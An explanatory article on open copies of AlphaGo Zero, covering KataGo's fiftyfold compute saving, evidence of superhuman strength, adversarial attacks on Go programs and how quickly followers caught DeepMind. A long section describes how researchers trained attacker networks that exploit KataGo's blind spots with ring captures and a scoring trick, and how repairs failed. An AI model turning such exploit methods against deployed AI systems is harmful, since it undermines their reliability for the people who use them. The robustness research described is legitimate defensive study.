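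An earlier version of Braun's program also tried to save computation, by searching the last part of long games less deeply and leaving those positions out of the main training data. As a result, the network lost the ability to convert a winning position. Around 30% of games reached the length limit without a result, and the guesses used in place of results made the next network worse. KataGo saves computation on decided positions too, but it keeps at least a tenth of them and always plays games to the end.

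*MiniZero* (Wu, Guei and colleagues, 2023) tested a schedule closer to KataGo's, which raised the number of playouts after two days. Its networks for 9-by-9 Go and Othello began with two playouts a move and finished with 200, using the same total as networks with a constant 16. They were weaker than the constant version for the first nine tenths of training and stronger at the end. The same schedule improved the score in only 25 of 57 Atari video games. In some games more search made training less efficient, and in others the early training with little search was wasted.

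## How the fiftyfold saving was measured, and what came after

ELF OpenGo is the best program to compare KataGo with because Facebook published its training data, used the same type of GPU and ended with a network of the same size, 20x256. Wu compared the two runs by GPU time and by number of network evaluations, and KataGo's total was about 50 times smaller on both measures.

### Two ways to count

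GPU time is the simpler measure. Facebook's run lasted about 16 days, but the team took its final network from a point before the end, so Wu counts 13 to 14 days on 2,000 V100s:

2,000 × 13.5 days = 27,000 GPU-days ≈ 74 GPU-years.

KataGo ran on about 27 V100s for 19 days:

27 × 19 days = 513 GPU-days ≈ 1.4 GPU-years.

The ratio is 53. KataGo's total includes the GPUs that trained and tested networks, while Facebook's covers only self-play. KataGo's self-play alone took 440 GPU-days, which would raise the ratio to 61.

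GPU time depends partly on how well a team's software keeps its hardware busy. To reduce this effect, Wu also counted network evaluations, weighting each one by the network's number of blocks times the square of its number of channels.

Wu could count KataGo's evaluations directly. For ELF OpenGo, he estimated the number from the average length of the published games and the 1,600 playouts per move. He then subtracted 20% because a search often reaches the same position by a different order of moves and can reuse the earlier result.

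A rough version of the estimate is easy to repeat, assuming 200 moves a game. Facebook's final network came after 1.29 million of the 1.5 million training steps, when the run had produced about 17.2 million games:

17.2 million × 200 × 1,600 × 0.8 ≈ 4.4 trillion evaluations.

A fiftieth of ELF OpenGo's total is about 90 billion evaluations for KataGo. ELF OpenGo's total is plausible for the hardware because it averages 1,900 evaluations a second on each V100 over 74 GPU-years, and the program ran at 1,800 to 2,100 playouts a second in Wu's test matches.

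Since the two measures agree, faster software can't explain much of the saving. KataGo needed far fewer evaluations to reach the same strength. The second measure slightly overstates KataGo's computation, because Wu counted every position as full-sized although at least half of the games used smaller boards.

### Equal strength

These figures mean little unless KataGo was at least as strong as ELF OpenGo. Wu played three matches of 400 games between the final versions, each on a single V100:

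| Search per move | KataGo's wins | KataGo's lead in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 playouts for both | 239 of 400 | 69 ± 36 |
| 9 seconds for both | 246 of 400 | 81 ± 36 |
| 7.5 seconds for both | 254 of 400 | 96 ± 37 |

In the second match, ELF OpenGo searched 16,000 playouts and evaluated 16 positions at a time, which took nine seconds. For the third, Wu sped it up by letting it evaluate 32 at a time, and he cut KataGo's time to match. The differences between the three results are within the margin of error. But if the two programs were equally strong, KataGo would score 239 or better less than once in 10,000 matches.

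Wu also rated both programs in a larger pool of about 21,000 games, with Leela Zero networks from throughout that project's history as opponents. Ratings from such a varied pool are less prone to inflation. KataGo finished about 76 points ahead of ELF OpenGo, consistent with the direct matches. KataGo must therefore have caught up before day 19, so the saving at equal strength would be slightly more than fiftyfold.

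### How firm the number is

Each side of the comparison is a single training run, and two of Wu's earlier networks had differed by 74 Elo points through chance alone. In KataGo's ablation runs, a loss of 74 points corresponded to 1.30 times as much computation. If that holds for the full runs, chance could shift the measured saving from 50 times to anywhere between about 40 and 65 times.

More importantly, Facebook wasn't trying to save computation. Its own team thought a training schedule half as long might have worked as well, which would reduce KataGo's advantage to about twenty-five-fold. The fiftyfold figure fairly describes the difference in how much computation the two projects used, but it overstates how much more efficient KataGo's method is.

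Neither total includes the compute used in development. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), an OpenAI study of how the compute needed for training falls over time, also counts only final runs and lists this as a limitation. KataGo's first serious run used up to 245 GPU-days. KataGo's ten ablation runs took about two days each, which adds perhaps 400 GPU-days if they used as many GPUs as the main run did at that stage. Facebook also trained a prototype on 2,000 GPUs for two weeks. Including all of these runs roughly doubles both totals and leaves the ratio near 50.

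### The comparison with Leela Zero

Wu's rougher comparison with Leela Zero, which gave a tenfold saving, has biases that mostly favour Leela Zero. Wu did not count the computation used to generate the games Leela Zero borrowed from Facebook's network. He also rated the programs at equal playouts, which gave Leela Zero's 40-block networks about twice as much computation per move as KataGo's, an advantage worth roughly 200 Elo points.

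Leela Zero's run also took years, and its slow pace had an advantage over Facebook's run, which had to keep 2,000 GPUs busy at once. When a few hundred computers play slowly, new networks reach them before they have played many games with the old ones, so little work goes out of date.

Leela Zero's early bugs, however, exaggerate KataGo's lead at first. This matters less by the end, and at equal thinking time the saving was probably more than tenfold.

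### What the ablations leave unexplained

The ablations explain a combined factor of about 9 of the fiftyfold saving, which leaves a factor of about 5.5. Part of this probably comes from starting with a small network, which saved a factor of about 1.6. Shortening Facebook's schedule might have saved another factor of two. Together these make 3.2, leaving only about 1.7 for everything else. Nobody has tested either estimate with a full run, and the saving from starting small would be lower if a large network learns more from each early game, as it might.

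Infrastructure can matter too, even though the evaluation count excludes idle hardware. Games on Facebook's system took so long that some of the training data came from outdated networks, so the program learned less from each evaluation than it might have.

KataGo differs from ELF OpenGo in many smaller ways that Wu never tested separately. For example, it averages the weights of recent networks. It also slightly flattens the policy's probabilities at the start of each search, which keeps the policy from putting too much probability on a few moves. This idea came from SAI, another program that replicated AlphaGo Zero. Any of these differences could contribute a few per cent to the saving, or a good deal more.

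If KataGo was 50 times as efficient as ELF OpenGo and ten times as efficient as Leela Zero, then Leela Zero was about five times as efficient as ELF OpenGo. Leela Zero lacked KataGo's techniques, but it had also started with a small network and run slowly. This suggests that ordinary differences in how the projects ran account for much of the missing factor. The evidence is weak, though, because the biases that favour Leela Zero make it look more efficient than it was.

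### DeepMind's own runs

Comparisons with DeepMind are less certain because its programs ran on TPUs. Wu puts AlphaZero's training for Go at about 41 TPU-years. DeepMind didn't publish a total for AlphaGo Zero, so outsiders have had to estimate one.

Dan Huang's *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* uses the rental price of TPUs to estimate what someone outside Google would have had to pay to repeat the experiment. That price probably includes a healthy profit for Google, and the estimate leaves out salaries. The computation takes 464,000 chip-hours, or 53 chip-years, nearly all on TPUs. This fits the three-day run. Spread over 72 hours, it would occupy about 6,400 chips, or roughly four for each of the 1,500 or so workers the run would have needed. The 40-day run produced six times as many games with a network twice as deep, so by the same reckoning it took more than 600 TPU-years.

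Counting evaluations makes it possible to compare the programs without converting TPUs into GPUs. The last column below applies the ELF OpenGo assumptions above (200 moves a game and a 20% reduction) to DeepMind's programs. The AlphaZero figure is based on an assumed 21 million games, or 30 for each of its 700,000 training steps.

| Training run | Chip time | Self-play evaluations, weighted by network size (KataGo = 1) |
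|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 53 TPU-years (estimate) | 14 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | over 600 TPU-years (estimate) | 170 |
| AlphaZero, Go | 41 TPU-years | 30 |
| ELF OpenGo, final network | 74 V100-years | 50 |
| KataGo, June 2019 | 1.4 V100-years | 1 |

KataGo used about a fiftieth of ELF OpenGo's computation, but perhaps a fourteenth of what AlphaGo Zero used in its first three days. These numbers are rough. AlphaZero appears to have done twice as many evaluations as the three-day AlphaGo Zero in less chip time, so either it used its chips much more efficiently or the estimate of 53 TPU-years for AlphaGo Zero is too high. The ratios also don't show whether the programs were equally strong, because nobody outside DeepMind could play its programs against KataGo.

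Another figure supports the estimate for the 40-day run. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, an interview from May 2026, the host Dwarkesh Patel puts AlphaGo Zero's training at 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, far more than for any other AI system of its time. A 40x256 network has about 47 million weights and uses each one for a multiplication and an addition at each of the board's 361 points, so one evaluation takes 34 billion operations. For 7.4 trillion evaluations, the total is 2.5 × 10²³, close to Patel's figure.

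Hernandez and Brown estimated that AlphaZero needed eight times less computation than AlphaGo Zero to reach the same level. They started from an earlier OpenAI estimate that AlphaZero's whole run took 4.4 times fewer operations. AlphaZero had caught up with AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 steps, so

4.4 × 700,000 / 390,000 ≈ 8.

This calculation seems to combine two versions of AlphaGo Zero. The factor of 4.4 fits only the 40-day run, because the table gives AlphaZero more evaluations than the three-day run. But in its AlphaZero preprint, DeepMind compared the program with the three-day version. If AlphaZero also matched that version after 390,000 steps, it had by then used about 17 units of computation, compared with AlphaGo Zero's 14, and so saved none. Hernandez and Brown treat the result as less representative than their long-term trends, because it covers a short period and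 one research group's work. Their main finding was that the computation needed to reach a fixed accuracy in image recognition fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

### KataGo's 2020 run

KataGo's next major run trained for 157 days between December 2019 and June 2020. According to KataGo's training history, it overtook the June 2019 run in 12 to 14 days with no more than 28 GPUs. That is at most 392 GPU-days, compared with 513 for the earlier run, a 1.3- to 1.5-fold saving. The developers estimated a 1.5- to 2-fold improvement in efficiency. Their higher figure may allow for Wu's cut to the learning rate late in the 2019 run, after 17.5 days, since such a cut usually gives a network a quick boost.

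Some of the improvement was already visible after 7.5 days, when both runs were about to retire their 15x192 networks and the new run's network was 185 Elo points stronger at equal playouts. Smaller networks improved as well. With extra training, a 10x128 network came within 30 points of the 15x192 network from 2019 with less than a third of the computation per evaluation, so a given strength now took less computation to use as well as to train.

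The developers didn't stop once they had matched the old result. They raised the number of GPUs to 36 on day 14 and to 46 on day 38, so the full run took

14 × 28 + 24 × 36 + 119 × 46 ≈ 6,700 GPU-days ≈ 18 GPU-years,

about 13 times as much as the 2019 run, if the chips were again V100s. In return, KataGo's best 20-block network gained about 740 Elo points. The final 40-block network was 1,000 points ahead of the 2019 one, but at equal playouts its larger size gives it about twice as much computation per move. All these ratings come mainly from games between KataGo's own networks, so the gap against unrelated programs could be smaller.

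Between day 117 and day 145, while the developers tried out various uses of outside data, the 40-block network gained only three points, which on its own would have suggested that the method had reached its limit. The developers then cut the learning rate twice, and the network gained almost 230 points in less than two weeks.

### The volunteer run

In November 2020 KataGo opened its training to volunteers and continued from where the previous run had stopped. By mid-November 2026, 1,520 people had contributed 106 million games, according to the project's status page, *About This Run*. That is 25 times as many games as in the June 2019 run. Far fewer people take part at any one time than in Leela Zero's best months. In the week before the count, 62 volunteers produced about 408,000 games, and 38% of those came from one volunteer.

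The volunteers have saved 5.4 billion training positions, 22 times as many as the June 2019 run did. They started with a 40-block network, which needs more than three times as much computation per evaluation as the 2019 average, and switched to a 60-block one in January 2022. If each position took about as much search as before and later networks needed at least as much computation per evaluation as the first, the whole run has used roughly the equivalent of 100 V100-years. That would be more computation than Facebook used for ELF OpenGo's final network, even though KataGo can reach that network's strength in about one GPU-year. The developers and volunteers have used the efficiency gains to make the program stronger, and each further improvement takes more computation.

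KataGo's design has also kept changing. In March 2022 the project replaced the search tree with a graph, in which different move orders that lead to the same position can share one entry. In January 2023 it introduced a new type of network that was about as strong as the 60-block one but faster. In spring 2026 it added two strong networks from a contributor and ZhiziGo, a company that supports his work. The contributor had trained the first mostly on KataGo's public data, with a new method for adjusting the weights.

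The largest recent change is the move to transformers, the type of network used in large language models. In a transformer, each point of the board can draw on information from any other point within a single layer, while global pooling passes on only a few summary numbers. KataGo first supported transformers in July 2026 and began using them for self-play in late August. In September the developers reported that training problems were probably still holding the transformers back. By mid-November, a transformer was the strongest network with a reliable rating.

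The project's main ratings compare networks at equal playouts, which favours large, slow ones. KataGo's developers estimate that each doubling of speed is worth 150 to 250 Elo points, so a network rated 200 points higher may be no better in practice if it takes twice as long. They describe the transformers as more efficient as well as stronger, so their lead should hold at equal time too.

### AutoGo

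Eric Jang, a robotics researcher, rebuilt AlphaGo in 2026 while on sabbatical. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he wanted to see whether faster GPUs had made some of KataGo's techniques unnecessary, and that he hoped to beat KataGo with less computation. Prime Intellect, a company that provides computing power, gave him about $10,000 worth. He spent about $4,000 of it on exploratory research and $3,000 on the final run, and used part of the rest to put the program online.

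AI coding agents did much of the work. With *AutoGo*, the project's code and instructions, the user describes an experiment to Anthropic's Claude, which writes the code, runs it on the GPUs and reports the results. Jang mostly used the Opus 4.6 and 4.7 models. He found them very good at tuning settings and at carrying out any experiment he described, but poor at deciding what to try next or when to give up on an idea. He often had to find bugs himself by asking Claude the right question about a strange result.

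Jang's best network won 80 of 104 games against a strong KataGo network from April 2026, one of the two from ZhiziGo. That is a 77% win rate, or a lead of about 210 Elo points, though with so few games the true rate is probably somewhere between roughly 69% and 85%. Jang doesn't say how many playouts or how much time either side had. By KataGo's own estimate, a program gains about 210 points from searching twice as fast, so the result can't show which network is better without those settings.

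The training is the other difficulty. AutoGo's website describes the network as "trained from self-play", but Jang says in the interview that he trained the online version against KataGo's models. He used best-response training, which keeps the opponent fixed and rewards the program for beating it. A program can learn to beat one opponent this way without becoming stronger against others. When he gave the interview in May, he was still checking whether his system could reach a high level from random play.

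Jang puts AutoGo's training at about 3,000 GPU-hours and KataGo's at 12,000. His comparison marks AlphaGo Zero and KataGo, but not AutoGo, as trained tabula rasa, meaning from random play with no outside games. He calls AutoGo's results preliminary. The two figures are for different tasks. KataGo started from nothing on V100s, while AutoGo had a very strong opponent to learn from and ran on much newer GPUs. AutoGo's 3,000 hours also exclude the years of volunteer computing used to train that opponent.

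Jang makes the same point about his low cost. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that being first always takes much more computation than catching up, because later developers can learn from the finished system. DeepMind had no strong program to train against, and it cared more about getting AlphaGo to work than about doing so cheaply.

He also thinks that compute multipliers, the factors by which individual techniques reduce the compute needed for training, overlap and matter less as hardware gets faster, because a developer can then leave out more of the techniques and still reach the goal. In his experiments, varying the number of playouts made little difference, and a network that started from a strong position didn't need KataGo's extra training targets. Training on 9-by-9 boards first remained very useful because it quickly teaches a network to judge finished positions.

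Jang calls these conclusions a "preliminary vibe guess", and most of his evidence comes from runs that had KataGo's help. KataGo's extra targets are most valuable when a network has to learn from the results of its own games which positions are good. They help less when a network trains against an expert, so his experiments can't show that they would be useless in a run from scratch. Overlap between techniques is plausible, and Wu's ablations couldn't rule it out because they removed one technique at a time. It is less plausible that the gains fade as hardware improves, because a technique that halves the number of evaluations still halves it on a faster chip, though the money saved may become too small to matter for a fixed goal.

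Jang also found that the choice between a transformer and an older type of network made little difference. Two months after the interview, KataGo's developers released transformers that they described as stronger and more efficient than all their earlier networks.

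## How strong the copies are and where they fail

Only games against professionals directly test whether any of the copies is superhuman. Games against a program already shown to be superhuman can test others indirectly, because a program that beats a superhuman one is usually superhuman itself. One exception, described below, beats KataGo but loses to amateurs. Self-play ratings are the weakest evidence, since they only track progress within one project. KataGo's developers, for example, can show that their newest networks beat their older ones.

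### What the word superhuman rests on

| Program | Games against professionals | Setting, or evidence used instead |
|---|---|---|
| Fine Art, January 2018 | won 30 of 34, giving two stones | online, on Tencent's server |
| Leela Zero, spring 2018 | beat Hajin Lee and several Chinese champions | casual online games |
| ELF OpenGo, prototype | won 20 of 20 | paid test games, no time limit for the humans |
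| ELF OpenGo, final network | none | beat the prototype |
| KataGo, June 2019 | none | beat ELF OpenGo's final network |
| KataGo, July 2026 | won one of three, giving two stones | formal match against the world's top player |

ELF OpenGo's prototype passed the best-controlled test. Fine Art's games were less formal, but it won nearly nine in ten while giving two stones, so it was much stronger than its opponents. Leela Zero's early wins would not be enough on their own to establish its strength. Better evidence came later, when its networks caught up with ELF OpenGo.

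The argument that KataGo's 2019 network is stronger than professionals rests on three results: the professionals lost to the prototype, the prototype lost to Facebook's final network, and that network lost to KataGo. But the prototype searched far more against the professionals than the programs did against each other. The argument is therefore sound for KataGo on a fast GPU with plenty of time, but less certain on slower hardware or with less time.

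Later networks need much less search to reach superhuman strength. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a KataGo network from December 2023 reaches it at 64 playouts a move. Such estimates are rough. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes KataGo without search as competitive with top professionals in one passage and as comparable to a top-100 European player in another.

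In July 2026 KataGo played three games in Seoul against Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player and one of the four who had lost to ELF OpenGo. Shin received a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He had five hours a game, then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during his turns. Shin resigned the first game after 245 moves, according to 이's *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (2026). He won the second by 4.5 points and, according to ifeng's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), the third by 11.5.

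PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* leaves the handicap out of its headline, though it changes what the result means. If two stones were worth 17 points, KataGo outplayed Shin by about 12 points in the second game and 5 or 6 in the third, enough to win an even game comfortably. These margins are only a rough guide, because a player who is ahead gives up points for safety, as Shin did by avoiding fights, and a program that is behind takes risks that can lose it more points. Still, the match suggests that KataGo, at 20 seconds a move, is roughly two stones stronger than the best human with five hours, a clear lead but a smaller one than many people had assumed. Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely, and ifeng cites a Korean newspaper's observation that KataGo had dominated earlier two-stone games against professionals.

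### Why self-play ratings inflate

A network's self-play rating can rise even if the network doesn't improve. If version 2 of a network wins 64% of its games against version 1, and version 3 wins 64% against version 2, each step is worth 100 Elo points. Version 3 is then rated 200 points above version 1, which predicts that it would win 76% of their games.

But nobody has played version 3 against version 1. Perhaps version 2 won by exploiting a weakness in version 1, and version 3 beat version 2 the same way. Version 3 may have lost whatever made version 2 good against version 1, and might lose to version 1 in 64% of games. The three versions would then be equally strong overall, like rock, paper and scissors, even though the rating rose by 200 points.

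More frequent comparisons can inflate the rating further. Suppose one game in ten is decided by a blunder that either side is equally likely to make. Even a perfect player then wins only 95% of its games, which corresponds to a gap of about 510 points. A direct match between the first and last networks of a run could never show a larger gap, but ten steps of 100 points each would add up to 1,000.

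Tian and colleagues checked ELF OpenGo's rating with Nash averaging. Every version plays every other version, and the method finds a mixture of versions that no single version beats on average. It then scores each version by its results against that mixture. In the example above, the mixture is one third of each version and all three score zero.

Facebook's team took a version of ELF OpenGo every 50,000 training steps and played the resulting 30 or so against each other in a full tournament. This required 435 pairings, compared with 29 if each version had played only its neighbours. The extra games revealed a decline in strength between steps 300,000 and 400,000 that the ordinary self-play rating had missed. In that stretch, a new version could beat its predecessor and still do worse against the rest.

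Nash averaging cannot detect a weakness that all the versions in the tournament share and none of them exploits.

### The missing match with AlphaGo

No copy ever played AlphaGo Master, AlphaGo Zero or AlphaZero, so any claim that a copy equals them is an inference. Tian and colleagues call their final network "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's 20-block networks.

The networks are the same size but may differ widely in strength. KataGo's 20-block networks, for example, gained hundreds of Elo points between 2019 and 2020.

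Anyone can use KataGo to search DeepMind's published game records for mistakes, but the result depends on KataGo's evaluations, which the comparison is partly meant to test. If both programs evaluate a position wrongly in the same way, the search will miss the mistake. Counting how often a copy chooses AlphaGo Zero's move is no better a measure of strength, since ELF OpenGo became stronger than professionals without matching their moves any more often.

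Common human opponents don't help much in comparing the programs either, because they lost nearly every game. At 95% confidence, AlphaGo's 60 straight online wins imply a lead of at least 500 Elo points over its opponents, and ELF OpenGo's 20 straight wins imply at least 300. AlphaGo's minimum is higher mainly because its streak contains more games, so the difference does not show that AlphaGo was stronger.

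DeepMind's published rating for AlphaGo Zero can't be compared with KataGo's ratings, because they come from separate pools with no player in common. KataGo has improved so much since 2019 that it is probably stronger than all of DeepMind's Go programs. ELF OpenGo and the first KataGo networks could be either stronger or weaker than DeepMind's programs.

### A program that beats KataGo and loses to amateurs

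All these comparisons involve opponents that try to play good Go. Wang and colleagues instead trained an adversarial policy, a program built only to beat one particular opponent. Their attacker played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and trained only on the positions where the attacker was to move, so it learned to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

The researchers also changed the attacker's tree search. An ordinary search uses its own network to guess the opponent's replies. This one drew a move from KataGo's network whenever it was KataGo's turn, so it looked ahead against the opponent it would face. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not use its weights.

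The attacker started with random weights and would have lost every game against a strong KataGo, so the researchers first trained it against early KataGo networks. They moved to later networks as its win rate rose, and finally gave KataGo more and more search. They also used KataGo's extra training targets, such as predicting which player will own each point at the end of the game, which let the attacker learn something even from games it lost.

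The first attacker took only 20 GPU-days on V100s to train. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search by exploiting the scoring rules. It secured one corner and left stones scattered in areas that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed, the attacker passed too, and the game ended. Human players would agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them. Under the computer rules, the stones stayed on the board, so KataGo got no points for the territory around them. The researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

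They repeated the training against the patched version, and the second attacker found a real weakness in KataGo's play. This run took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the computation used to train the KataGo network it attacked, the strongest available at the time. With 600 playouts a move, the attacker achieved these results:

| KataGo's playouts per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
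| no search (patched) | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 (patched) | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helps KataGo, but not nearly enough. Ten million playouts per move is 125 times as much search as ELF OpenGo used against the Korean professionals, and it takes KataGo more than an hour on a high-end home computer.

The attacker gets KataGo to build a closed ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from the outside and captures it all at once. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the ring. A human player can see the danger much earlier.

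Amateurs beat this attacker, although it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. This is the rock-paper-scissors pattern again, and it is too large for a single Elo rating to represent. The attack doesn't contradict the claim that KataGo is superhuman in ordinary games, because those games almost never produce such rings.

Wang and colleagues trained the attacker only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, partly because the attacker's search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponent's, but they are high for a player that loses to amateurs.

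Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the research team, then studied the attacker's games and learned the strategy. Without computer help during play, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. He won even after giving the bot nine stones, a handicap with which a professional would beat practically anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each searched 100,000 playouts a move. Others later used the same kind of attack to beat ELF OpenGo, Fine Art and SAI.

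### Attempts at a repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of the self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. This worked against the original attacker, which by May 2023 lost all 50 test games to a KataGo searching only 32 playouts.

The researchers trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days against the repaired networks. It then won 47% of its games at 4,096 playouts and 17.5% at 100,000, still using rings but slightly different ones. KataGo had learned to defend against the examples in its training without learning the general rule.

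Further training of this kind did not fix the weakness. Tseng and colleagues built a new attacker that beat KataGo's December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 playouts. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of their study, gives the attacker's win rate at 65,536 playouts as 27%. KataGo's developers added positions from this attack to the training in February 2024. Another attacker, which used larger, oblong rings, then won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, also at 65,536 playouts. Because the two attackers were different, the higher win rate doesn't mean that KataGo had become easier to beat.

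They also found a weakness that doesn't involve a ring. KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and plays as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The attacker uses the extra move to revive a dead group. It won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 playouts, after training with 6% as much computation as KataGo. The attack works less well when KataGo searches more. The blunder is strange because KataGo's input marks the moves that this rule forbids.

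In the most thorough defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the attacker, then the attacker against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the latest attacker and the rest were ordinary self-play. The final KataGo beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds, but the ninth-round attacker still won 42% of its games against it at 65,536 playouts.

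They then trained a separate attacker against the final KataGo, with less than 5% of the computation used to train KataGo itself. The attacker won 81% of its games when KataGo searched 512 playouts, but only 4% at 4,096. So the defence did make it harder to attack KataGo with little computation. Finding new attacks had taken 18 times as much computation as training against them, which limited how many kinds of ring KataGo could learn from.

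KataGo's developer had suggested that the weakness came from the type of network. All these programs used convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information mainly from neighbouring points. Such a network might learn a local method of judging whether a group is alive, and that method might fail for large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a transformer, whose layers span the whole board, on games it played against itself. The transformer won two of three games against professionals, and they estimate that it reaches top human level with 32,768 playouts. With 65,536 playouts, it still lost 78% of its games to an attacker trained against it. Even the original attacker, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 playouts.

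Convolution is therefore not the main cause, and switching to a transformer does not by itself protect a program. The experiment doesn't show how KataGo's much stronger transformers of 2026 would do, and a deeper network might still solve the problem.

The researchers now suspect that self-play causes this weakness. A program that only plays copies of itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots, so neither side learns to build or attack these rings. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) cites Trudeau and Bowling, who found that self-play from the opening position can give too little training on important positions deep in the game. KataGo addresses this by starting some games from ring positions, but this only covers positions that somebody has already thought of. Training against a varied population of opponents might reveal more of these positions, but it would take more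 computation.

*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists the attacks on KataGo, along with ELF OpenGo's trouble with ladders, as imperfections of AlphaZero-style training. Its solvers prove whether a group can survive by searching only the relevant part of the board. An unfamiliar shape can't make a proof wrong, but each proof covers only one local problem and doesn't choose moves for a whole game.

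The copies thus reproduced AlphaGo's ordinary playing strength and probably a weakness of its method as well. Ring attacks work against programs with separate code and different training histories. KataGo and ELF OpenGo each learned only from their own games, so neither could have picked up the weakness from the other's data. But these programs share the method they took from DeepMind's papers.

Nobody outside DeepMind could test AlphaGo itself. The closest evidence comes from Timbers and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the AlphaZero paper. They trained an attacker against a private replica of AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues report that the attacker won 90% of its games when the replica played without search and 65% when the replica used 800 playouts a move. They estimate that the replica with 800 playouts was at least as strong as a top-200 professional.

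## What the speed of the followers says about a leader's advantage

The other groups' lag behind DeepMind depends on which event it is measured from. The table lists the date of the first good evidence that each program was superhuman, and how many months that was after the match against Lee Sedol in March 2016 and after the AlphaGo Zero paper in October 2017. KataGo appears twice because its first run only just passed human level.

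| Program | Evidence | Date | Months after the match | Months after the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine Art | won about 90% of online games against champions | March 2017 | 12 | 7 months before it |
| Leela Zero | beat Hajin Lee, then Chinese champions | March–April 2018 | 24–25 | 5–6 |
| PhoenixGo | won more than 200 games in a row | April 2018 | 25 | 6 |
| ELF OpenGo | prototype that beat four Korean professionals | April 2018 | 25 | 6 |
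| KataGo, first run | ended just above human level | February 2019 | 35 | 16 |
| KataGo, second run | overtook ELF OpenGo | June 2019 | 39 | 20 |

ELF OpenGo came 25 months after the match but only six months after the paper, so the estimate of DeepMind's lead depends on which date we count from.

The 25 months include a long period when Facebook wasn't trying. Its team began in early 2018, nearly two years after the match, by which time DeepMind had already described a simpler and better method. So the public waited roughly 25 months for a superhuman program it could download, but a capable team needs closer to six months to copy a method from a good description.

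Six months is slightly too short, though, because DeepMind had its result before anyone else could read about it. The longer AlphaGo Zero run took 40 days, and writing and reviewing a paper takes months more. DeepMind had also kept its win over Fan Hui quiet for about three months.

Fine Art used the first AlphaGo design and passed the professionals a year after the match, seven months before the paper. A large company that started immediately therefore needed about a year. KataGo's lags are longer partly because Wu had to find ways to do the same work on fewer than 30 GPUs.

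These dates mark when each program passed human players, which is easier than catching up with DeepMind. After AlphaGo lost a game to Lee in 2016, Yudkowsky (2016) wrote in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* that it might take several years to find out what truly superhuman play looks like. AlphaGo Master was playing at that level within ten months, and when Fine Art passed the professionals, it had not yet caught up with Master.

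### Why following was easy in Go

The argument that leads are short is that a follower can mostly avoid the failed attempts a pioneer has to make. Once DeepMind had shown that self-play from random moves works, Pascutto released code within six days and Facebook's team needed only a few months. Very different kinds of organisation succeeded, and by early 2019 Tian and colleagues listed four other open replications (Leela Zero, PhoenixGo, AQ and MiniGo) and five closed programs from other developers, including the less well-known Dolbaram and Baduki. If Go is typical, a leading AI developer that hopes to use its head start for careful testing has only months to do so.

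But DeepMind did nearly everything a leader can do to help its rivals except share its code. For one thing, it published its method. The 21 months between its first AlphaGo paper and the AlphaGo Zero paper give some idea of what happens when a leader doesn't publish. DeepMind kept improving AlphaGo during that time but did not describe the improvements in a paper. Companies working from the first paper built programs of professional strength or better, but there is no sign that any of these programs matched Master or trained without human games. Within about six months of the second paper, three teams had superhuman programs based on the new method.

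DeepMind also retired AlphaGo from competition in May 2017 and turned to other games and problems, which gave the followers a nearly fixed target. It had little commercial reason to do otherwise, since a Go program earns little money and publishing brought the company much attention.

Go also made it easier to catch up, because nobody needed DeepMind's data. A follower can generate as many games as its computers allow, and the rules determine who won each one. A company trying to copy a medical system can't generate patients, and may have to wait months or years to learn whether a treatment worked.

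### What a silent leader would have held

Fine Art is the closest real example of a leading program whose developers said little about it and kept training it. If it won over 90% of its games against the open programs in 2019, as Ohashi estimated, it was more than 380 Elo points ahead of them. Its lead had been interrupted the year before, when it lost to PhoenixGo.

DeepMind could have held a larger lead. The chips that trained AlphaZero for Go in three days could have done 120 such runs in a year. KataGo's 2020 run gives a rough idea of how much extra training helps. With 13 times the computation of the 2019 run and some improvements in method, its 20-block networks gained about 740 Elo points, enough to win nearly 99 games in 100. Even if that figure is inflated, DeepMind could probably have kept beating every follower for years had it published nothing.

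It could not have stopped them from beating human professionals, because Fine Art did that using only the first paper. To prevent this, DeepMind would have had to keep AlphaGo secret from the start, without publishing the *Nature* paper or playing the match in Seoul. A developer that shows or sells what it has built reveals that its method works, even if it keeps the method itself secret.

The open programs would have been set back more if DeepMind had not published its methods. Pascutto and Tian had both worked on Go programs before October 2017, but neither had shown that his program could beat top professionals. Both succeeded with DeepMind's newer method. Someone else would probably have found that method eventually, since its main parts were already public, but nobody can say when.

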